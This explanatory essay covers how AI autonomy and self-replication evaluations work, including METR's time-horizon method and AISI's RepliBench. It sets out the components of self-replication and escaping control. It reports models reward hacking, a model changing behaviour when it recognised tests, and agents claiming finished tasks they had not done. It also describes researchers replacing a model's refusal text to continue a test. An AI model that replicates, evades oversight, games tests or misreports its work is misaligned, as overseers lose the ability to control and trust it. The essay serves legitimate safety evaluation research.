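# Why autonomy and self-replication evaluations need early longitudinal baselines

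## What autonomy and self-replication tests measure, and when they are run

An autonomy evaluation measures how much work an advanced AI system can finish without human help. Evaluators give the system a job, such as finding the fault in a program, and leave it alone until it succeeds, fails or runs out of budget. A self-replication evaluation measures whether a system could obtain money or computing power, copy itself onto other computers and keep the copies running, all without human help. AI companies run such tests on their own models, as do outside bodies including the UK government's AI Security Institute and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

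Many of these tests take place shortly before a company releases a model. The argument for starting much earlier and testing every important model is that a record would already exist when a system nears a dangerous level. Whether that argument holds depends on how AI capabilities grow, how long precautions take to prepare and what the tests actually measure.

### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to a scaffold, software that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the job ends. For an early study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), researchers built four agents by connecting OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to tools and letting the models reason in writing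 and break tasks into steps. Scaffolds have since become more elaborate. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said that a model would take something like 10 to 50 actions on a long task. In many of the scaffolds he described, the model would first propose several possible actions, review them and pick the best.

A test score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. The same model can fail a task with a crude scaffold and pass it with a better one. The score also depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. The 2023 study warned that its results set no upper limit on the risk from a model, because someone could later build a stronger agent around it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that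 evaluators document the system version, the test environment, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a higher score two years later reflects a better model or better software around it.

### Capability, propensity and loss of control

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate families of tests for capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do when someone seriously tries to get it to, and propensity is what it tends to do.

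Headlines can easily obscure the difference between capability and propensity. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that nine AI systems copied themselves after researchers assigned them the task. The result is evidence about capability, but it leaves open whether any of the nine would copy itself unasked. An example of propensity is current models' tendency to look for some way to cheat when given a really hard problem, which the podcaster Robert Wiblin highlights from a METR risk report.

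Capability is worth testing even though a model may have no tendency to misuse it, because a human can supply the bad intention. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. A model's tendencies are also awkward to test, because some models now recognise a test and behave differently in it. *The Singapore Consensus* cites Claude 4.6, which remarked so often on being under evaluation that the testing firm Apollo Research concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

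Both kinds of evaluation are relevant to concerns about loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For that to happen, a system would need abilities that undermine control, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. The relevant abilities they list include deception, persuasion, autonomous action and replication.

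The tests cover long unaided work because, to escape control, a system would have to carry out a plan with many parts over an extended period and recover when something went wrong. They cover self-replication because switching off a misbehaving system doesn't solve the problem if copies are running on machines that nobody has located. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) breaks self-replication into obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new machines, acquiring resources, and keeping access to the machines.

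Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus* treats existing replication results as early evidence about components, which falls well short of showing that current systems could escape control altogether.

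Autonomy tests also help assess whether AI systems could take over much of the labour of AI research. Rein told AXRP that this was METR's greatest concern, as it could speed up progress until developers' methods of checking their own models no longer worked. This is one reason the tests focus so heavily on software engineering and machine learning.

### Thresholds

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government has said it will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define their own in published safety frameworks, while regulators have treated the amount of computation used for training as a stand-in for capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

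Some thresholds are deliberately set below the level of danger to serve as alarms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's plan for an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. To set this threshold sensibly, the company needs some idea of how much capability can increase between rounds, which a single test cannot show. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise recommends that developers report a capability well before the risk becomes unacceptable, and says that company thresholds are often poorly defined.

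In 2025, Rein said, as a rough heuristic, that METR would be a lot more concerned once agents could handle about a week of human work, but added that nobody there really knew where the threshold was. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best agents could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, but still fell short of people on work that calls for judgment.

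### Two meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" has two senses in this field. Evaluators often use it for the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, which is more clearly called a human time estimate. A longitudinal baseline is a record of results from comparable tests on successive models that evaluators use to judge later results.

Suppose three data scientists each write a short script to process a spreadsheet file, taking 5, 10 and 20 minutes. According to Rein, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts so that one slow person does not dominate the figure. The cube root of 5 × 10 × 20 is 10, so the task's human time estimate is 10 minutes. This estimate stays the same whichever model attempts the task.

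Suppose that three models, released a year apart, complete the script in one, four and nine of ten attempts. Those three scores, with notes on how the evaluators obtained them, form a small longitudinal baseline. Evaluators often use the two kinds of number together. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used human time estimates to give each model a time horizon, the task length at which they expect it to succeed half the time, and then ordered the models by release date.

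### One late test, or a series from early on

Suppose evaluators want to know whether an AI model can rent a server and install a working copy of a model on it. They could wait until there is cause for suspicion, perhaps because a new model is unusually good at running computer systems, and then run a one-off test, examining that model closely for a few weeks before release. Under a different plan, they would already have given the same kind of test to every major model for years, including those that had no chance of passing.

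If the new model succeeds in three attempts out of ten, the company learns from a one-off test only that the ability is partly there. It needs the series to know whether models have been stuck at three out of ten for two years or were at zero six months ago, and those two histories call for different responses. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, likewise advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve in METR's results more than the current point on it.

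A one-off test costs less, uses the best methods available at the time, and need not be compatible with tests from years earlier. Not every pre-release test is a one-off, however. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its GPT-5 evaluation as assessing both that model and "near-future models", and judging models that do not yet exist requires some view of the pace of change.

Using earlier models as a warning goes back at least to 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers test weaker models before a large training run and try to forecast how the new one will score. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) raised the possibility of scaling laws for dangerous capabilities, formulas that would predict them from a model's data, algorithm and computing power. Practice has lagged, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still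 lists the lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains as a gap in the field.

The case for an early series rests on four premises, each of which the evidence could support or undermine.

1. Capability grows measurably before it is dangerous. A record gives warning only if weaker models already score something and the scores climb in steps small enough to notice. Shevlane and colleagues, who want developers to study weaker models, also observe that general-purpose systems tend to display new abilities that are hard to forecast. If an ability can go from absent to dangerous between one release and the next, a long row of zeros would be false comfort. On the other side, Rein had been very sceptical that the haphazard decisions of individual companies could add up to a steady trend, and changed position when METR's data on software tasks showed one.

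2. Safeguards take time to build. Bengio and colleagues judge that managing loss of control could require substantial preparation in advance, and they describe an "evidence dilemma": early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should set up reporting by AI developers before catastrophically dangerous systems exist. The premise would fail if a company could deal with a bad result in a day or two, simply by withholding the model. But withholding a model from the public does not protect it from theft, and it does not settle how the company's own staff may use it.

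3. Evaluators cannot recover all past results later. METR's own history counts against the strongest version of this. By Rein's recollection, the first draft of its graph, in December 2024, covered only that year's models, and the team then went back and added older ones as far as GPT-2, from 2019. So evaluators can rebuild a good deal of the record. What they cannot always do is repeat the test in the same form. GPT-2 only continues a piece of text, so on the easiest questions researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to each answer, but that method does not work for long tasks. Companies also retire old models, after which outsiders may have no way to test them at all.

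4. The measure tracks the danger. A series could be long, careful and comparable, and still be a record of the wrong thing. Rein concedes that METR chose software tasks partly because a program can check the answers automatically. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, put the difficulty this way: if runaway AI research takes five skills, it matters enormously whether AI has four of them or all five, and a benchmark may not cover the one that is missing. Rein called the concern legitimate. *The Closing Window*, although it favours early tracking, accepts that turning benchmark results into a level of risk is hard.

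The last premise is the most disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from METR's benchmark imply. Another objection is that early test suites become less useful as models improve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote while working at METR that its software tasks were nearly saturated, meaning that the best models did too well for the suite to tell them apart. Evaluators could also spend their time on other risks. Bengio and colleagues find growing evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks, while loss of control remains hypothetical.

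## How task length is used to track autonomy

Benchmarks usually have a short useful life. If weak models can score on one at all, stronger models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. To get around this, METR rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person. This puts a three-second question and an eight-hour engineering job on the same scale, so models from 2019 and 2026 can be plotted on one graph.

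METR introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon, in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and usually quotes it at a 50% success rate. The revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), added newer models such as OpenAI's o3.

### From tasks to a time horizon

The method begins with a set of tasks, which numbered 170 in the 2025 paper. Most of the longer ones come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven more, from RE-Bench, are eight-hour machine learning research problems. METR wrote the remaining 66, which take a person at most 30 seconds, because models from before 2023 failed everything longer than a minute and would all have scored zero without them.

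One task at the bottom of the range is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every attempt.

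METR then needs an estimate of how long each task takes a person. It collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours, mostly from professionals with about five years' experience. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR averaged the times of successful attempts. For 21 tasks without usable times, it relied on its researchers' estimates.

Leaving out failed human attempts matters because a person giving up after six hours is also evidence that the task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Leaving those attempts out therefore probably biases METR's published horizons downward.

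Next, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks. They then make six independent runs on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in total, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets the score without doing the job. The process takes at least a week or two.

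Each run counts as a success or a failure. On the RE-Bench problems, where a solution can be better or worse, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits a curve to the results, using this formula from the paper:

$$p_{\text{success}}(\text{agent},\text{task})=\sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}}-\log t_{\text{task}})\cdot\beta_{\text{agent}}\big)$$

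Here *t* is the human time estimate for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns any number into a probability. If a task is as long as the agent's horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and the predicted success rate is σ(0), or one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length from five minutes to ten counts for as much as doubling it from five hours to ten.

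Suppose a hypothetical model passes 77% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 77 to 23 on the short tasks and 23 to 77 on the long ones, and the natural logarithms of those odds are +1.2 and −1.2. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so the model's log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling, which is the value of β if the logarithms in the formula are to base 2.

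The log-odds reach zero, an even chance of success, halfway along, two doublings above 15 minutes. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore one hour, although it never attempted a one-hour task. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.4, which the curve reaches 2.3 doublings below one hour, at about 12 minutes. The formula predicts a 14% success rate on an eight-hour task. METR does the same with tasks of many lengths, choosing the *h* and β that best fit all the results and giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar problems.

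METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the points into a line.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

This approach assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. That is mostly true in METR's suite, where Kwa and colleagues report that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to exceptions, such as simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and AI systems fail, and jobs that would take a person an extremely long time and that AI does fast.

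Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate each task's difficulty from which systems could solve it. They did not assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Human time was a good guide to difficulty over the whole range of tasks. But the relationship was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one.

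A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both jumps are tenfold and look the same on METR's graph. This problem mainly affects models of GPT-4's generation, which have horizons between two and 15 minutes. For some of them, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's error bars. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that the ability scores from their statistical model, before conversion into human time, trace almost the same curve as METR's once rescaled, so the overall picture of progress does not depend much on the flat stretch.

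Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a much poorer guide to whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and 2026 work by Mertens and colleagues that found human time predicted little across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such areas, employers or governments may learn very little from a time horizon about which jobs an AI system can do.

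A different problem with very long tasks is that they may be easier to divide than short ones. Cotra observes that debugging a single failing test is hard to split among several people, whereas a project of many months usually consists of smaller jobs with handovers between them. If such projects divide cleanly enough, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, and a horizon measured in months would no longer describe a limit. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project so well that nobody needs the whole picture might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed rating long tasks by how quickly a large team could finish them.

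### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

METR's "time horizon" measures task length by how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs, though the name can suggest the time an agent can work before it loses track of the task. A two-hour task is one that takes a person two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When an AI system attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in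 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Retrying a task that such an agent has failed will therefore often not help.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* estimates that, if horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 80% success on a task about 14 months after reaching 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

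A task's length also depends on who is timed, and METR times skilled people who are new to the project. When METR tested how much this matters on a few real problems from its own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained that code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take someone who knew the code well between seven and 24 minutes.

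A model cannot reach a long time horizon by completing many short tasks. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them side by side. A typical long task in its suite is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From two seconds to a working week

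The table follows the series from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a model that Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 seconds | not given | Kwa and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*; interval from METR |
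| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

The increase from two seconds to 12 hours is a little over 14 doublings in seven years, but no single figure in the table is very reliable. METR ran GPT-2 only on the shortest tasks and entered zero for the rest, because the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on them. At the other end, the intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap across most of their range. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR had often estimated how long they take humans without timing anyone. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

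*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives the longest horizons. The older task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so METR added much longer tasks. The working-week figure that Faisal reports comes from this update and covers models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

METR is more confident in the growth rate of time horizons than in any individual horizon. If its tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is overestimated by a similar factor, which leaves the growth rate about the same. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate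 could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated the length of those tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

METR has published three main doubling times, and they do not all cover the same years.

- In the 2025 paper, horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. The first version put it at 212 days, and the revised version at 207, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.
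- In January 2026, METR estimated 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Part of the difference comes from the change of tasks, since the old suite gave 165 days for the same period.
- In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over a year. Horizons grow about threefold if they double every seven months, sevenfold if they double every 4.3 months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. The November interval allows for anything from a fivefold to a fiftyfold increase.

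The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked progress on a different set of tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months from the cyber results and describes it as an upper bound, so progress may have been faster.

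AISI's results on software tasks can be roughly compared with METR's. Suppose that success on AISI's tasks falls with length as it did for the invented model above, whose 80% horizon was one-fifth of its 50% horizon, as it is for many real models. Going from 5% to 40% success at a fixed task length would then take about four doublings of the horizon. The rise took some 20 months, so the horizon would have doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's estimates for the same years.

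AISI's results are useful mainly because they come from a second organisation, using tasks that METR did not write. However, they are only partly independent. AISI borrowed METR's method for the cyber trend, and it relied on experts' estimates of task length, whereas METR mostly timed people. Both organisations also chose tasks with clear goals, so agreement between their results does not show whether such tasks resemble ordinary work.

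### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's researchers worried from the start that their tasks were tidier than real work. For the 2025 paper, they checked their longer tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, real-time coordination with others, or an unfamiliar situation. The average task had about three of these features, and none had more than eight. Producing a decent research paper would have at least nine. Each additional feature lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points beyond what task length would predict.

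However, messiness did not appear to slow progress. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves of the suite. This is METR's best evidence that progress is as fast on more realistic work, but it comes from tasks that were not very messy. Kwa and colleagues accept that the trend could be meaningfully slower on a software engineer's work.

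Automatic scoring also makes the tasks easier. A program can check whether code passes a set of tests, but a colleague would also ask whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project and is documented. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated none of them better than borderline useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A likely reason for the gap, according to the article, is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can immediately check whether an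 attempt succeeded. There is no such check for whether a research direction is promising.

Models are weaker at these judgment tasks than at coding, but the tasks are too new to have a trend, so only another round of results could show whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar limit to its own evidence. The measures on which it saw progress speed up were mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and the speed-up may not extend to other work.

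OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how often agents complete the research tasks that OpenAI staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. Success rates also varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed in 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

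Agents at OpenAI had slightly less than an even chance of completing tasks of two to four hours, when the best models had a horizon of about a working week on METR's suite. If a working week is 40 hours, the benchmark horizon is ten to 20 times the one at OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, an earlier report from September, said the company's agents could carry out research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This applied to well-defined tasks under human direction, and much of researchers' daily work is neither well defined nor easy to hand over.

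Naam makes the most detailed case that benchmark horizons are misleading. He compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that, for the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. When he instead uses the best model available on 1 September 2026, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

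Naam estimated his benchmark figures from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, rather than using METR measurements. Any error in the conversion affects his ratios. His choice of an 80% success rate makes the gap larger. METR made sure that a person had completed every task in its original suite at least once, but nobody checks in advance that a job at a company is possible. If one job in five were impossible or too vague to finish, even a perfect agent could not get past 80%. Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum to his article, but it is hard to judge how much of the gap they explain without knowing how common they are at OpenAI or Google.

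Even so, a large gap remains without any conversion, as METR's own caveats suggest it would. METR advises readers to think of its horizons as what a newcomer could do, on tidy tasks, in a few technical fields. Newcomers took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's two to four hours refer to the time of staff who know the code, that difference could account for most of the tenfold to twentyfold gap at a 50% success rate. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. Naam is right that the benchmark level does not carry over to the workplace, and a reader who took "a working week" to mean a week of an OpenAI researcher's job would be badly wrong.

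Naam's case against the slope is weaker. Under the assumption used in the AISI comparison, the rise from 23% to 46% at OpenAI corresponds to about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. That is close to METR's trend and is based on real work. Naam's slower figure also uses OpenAI's data, but it covers a shorter period and measures the 80% horizon, which depends on failures in very short tasks. If many of those failures have little to do with ability, the 80% horizon will barely change even as agents get much better at longer tasks.

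Neither calculation is conclusive, because the tasks at OpenAI change over time. Researchers there have been giving agents increasingly complex work, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have learned which jobs agents do well, which would exaggerate it. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would avoid both problems, but no company has published such a set.

Anthropic has released less than either OpenAI or Google. Naam complains that when METR studied the company's internal data in November 2026, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. For now, the claim that real work is improving more slowly than the benchmarks is based on a few months of figures from two companies.

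## How self-replication is tested in parts and tracked

A fully realistic test of self-replication would let an AI system acquire real money and computers, install itself where its developers could not reach it, and resist shutdown. If the system succeeded, the test would have caused the accident it was meant to give warning of. Evaluators therefore use closed environments with simulated cloud companies, payment services and victims. But these environments rarely cover the whole process, because real networks and their defences are hard to imitate convincingly.

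Testing each step separately also gives more informative results. A model that gets stuck at the first step and one that gets stuck at the last both score zero on a test of the whole process. Separate tests can distinguish the two models and show improvement long before any model completes the process. METR added very short tasks to its time-horizon suite for a similar reason.

### The 2023 pilot

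Megan Kinniment and others at METR (then ARC Evals) made an early attempt at such tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They wanted to measure and forecast "autonomous replication and adaptation" so that developers could plan security and monitoring around it. A system with this ability must be able to copy itself, recognise when a strategy has failed, and try another. It doesn't have to be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because someone else could leak or steal them.

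The researchers chose 12 tasks that they considered easier than replicating in the real world. The easiest was finding a password in a computer's files. Harder ones included setting up an open-source language model on a rented server, and tricking a consenting student, played by a researcher, into giving away a login. The team varied the obstacles because scores on very similar tasks would all jump together when one ability improved.

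The study's four agents each attempted every task once. They completed nine of the 48 runs, covering only four tasks: the password search, a phone call placed through software, and two searches for information online. Many of the failures were basic, such as inventing results, misdiagnosing errors or repeating the same failing action. The researchers concluded that all four agents were far from being able to replicate.

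They were less sure what this implied about future models. They knew of no evidence that scores on such tests rise smoothly as models get larger. The results also gave little assurance about a next generation trained with 100 times as much effective computing power, unless evaluators also tested it partway through training. To make forecasting easier, the researchers suggested using more tasks, looking for tasks on which scores improve gradually, and developing cheaper tests that evaluators could run more often. Their own tests were too laborious for frequent use because a person monitored every run and often had to review the agent's actions before they took effect. Agents also attempted each task only once, so a single lucky run would have raised an agent's score by eight percentage points.

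### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, a much larger set of tests, followed in April 2025. To decide what to test, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AISI started from successful replication, listed what it would require, and broke each requirement down into abilities small enough to test. This produced 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks by one of AISI's counts and 65 by another. They cover AISI's four parts of self-replication, which are obtaining resources, obtaining weights, installing copies, and persistence. Tasks on obtaining resources include opening accounts and passing identity checks. Tasks on obtaining weights involve security measures of varying strength. One family on installing copies also tests whether the copy can install another copy. Persistence includes both keeping access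 to the machines and staying out of human control for a long period.

AISI tested seven models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies the best of them as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

A pass@10 score is the probability that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

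$$\text{pass@10}=1-(1-p)^{10}$$

Setting this to 50% gives a *p* of about 6.7%, so a model can reach 50% on a task that it fails 14 times out of 15. This generous standard is reasonable for steps where failure has no consequences, since an AI system that can keep trying needs to succeed only once, but it makes much less sense for steps where one clumsy attempt would alert the machine's owner.

On the hardest version of each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 score above 50% in only nine of the 20 families. The count of 15 families reflects a fair level of ability across all of a family's tasks, including the easy versions, while the nine are those where the model could still succeed against the strongest obstacles AISI had built. In at least six families, then, its success depended on easier conditions. Neither count shows that the model is three-quarters of the way to replicating, although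 quoting only the 15 makes it look that way.

Having both easy and hard versions also helps track progress, because the easy ones show when an ability first appears and the hard ones can still separate models after all of them pass the easy ones.

The models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as ordering suitable servers from a cloud provider or making cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity check that financial companies use to verify new customers, and struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights or to set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI expected the next models to do substantially better on the identity check because better image generators had come out since the test. One of the clearest barriers in the results could therefore disappear even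 if models got no better at planning or working alone.

Some failures had causes other than a lack of ability. AISI found that some models reported finishing a task without taking any action, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Researchers in the 2023 pilot had dealt with refusals by replacing the model's statement that it could not do a task with a statement that it would make a plan. Without a step like this, a model that is more reluctant than its predecessor can look less capable.

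### AISI's results from 2023 to 2025

UK AISI has used part of RepliBench to compare models over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 families, chosen from all four areas. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. These rates are averages over individual attempts, so they are not comparable with the pass@10 scores.

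These results provide a very limited longitudinal baseline. The report gives figures for only two dates. Its chart includes other models without naming them, so outsiders cannot match their scores to particular releases or check them. The latest known public results are from the third quarter of 2025, more than a year ago. METR has updated its time-horizon series repeatedly since then.

AISI also assembled the start of the series after the fact. It began evaluating models in November 2023 and published RepliBench in 2025, but it plots each model at its original release date. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version, which may make progress look slower than it was.

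A rise from 5% to 60% does not mean that models are 60% of the way to self-replication, because an average can hide weaknesses. A model that always succeeds on six of the 11 families and succeeds 12% of the time on the other five averages 60%, as does a model that succeeds 60% of the time on every family. If replication requires all 11 abilities, the first model has five serious weak points.

AISI's results look more like the first case. The strongest models in 2025 did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled with the later stages, copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. A real attempt would also require them to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.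 It also warned that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them and does not always build a scaffold for the specific test.

### From parts to the whole

AISI concludes that a model that cannot perform all the component tasks of self-replication probably cannot replicate, but a model that can perform them all may still be unable to. A developer can therefore support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, by showing that the model lacks an ability it would need to replicate.

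That argument works only if the ability is necessary, and failing at one route to a goal proves less when there are others. An AI system that fails identity checks could have a human accomplice, or could break into computers instead of renting them. A model also doesn't need to defeat its developer's security if its weights are already public. When Air and colleagues tested whether agents could copy a model onto another machine, some agents downloaded the weights from a public website without being prompted to.

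The argument also assumes good elicitation. A failure caused by reluctance or a poor scaffold is weak evidence of inability.

A model can pass a test of every part and still often fail to replicate from start to finish, because errors accumulate. If replication takes ten steps and success at each is independent of the others, a model that succeeds at each step half the time would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. The completion rate would be 11% at 80% success per step, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%.

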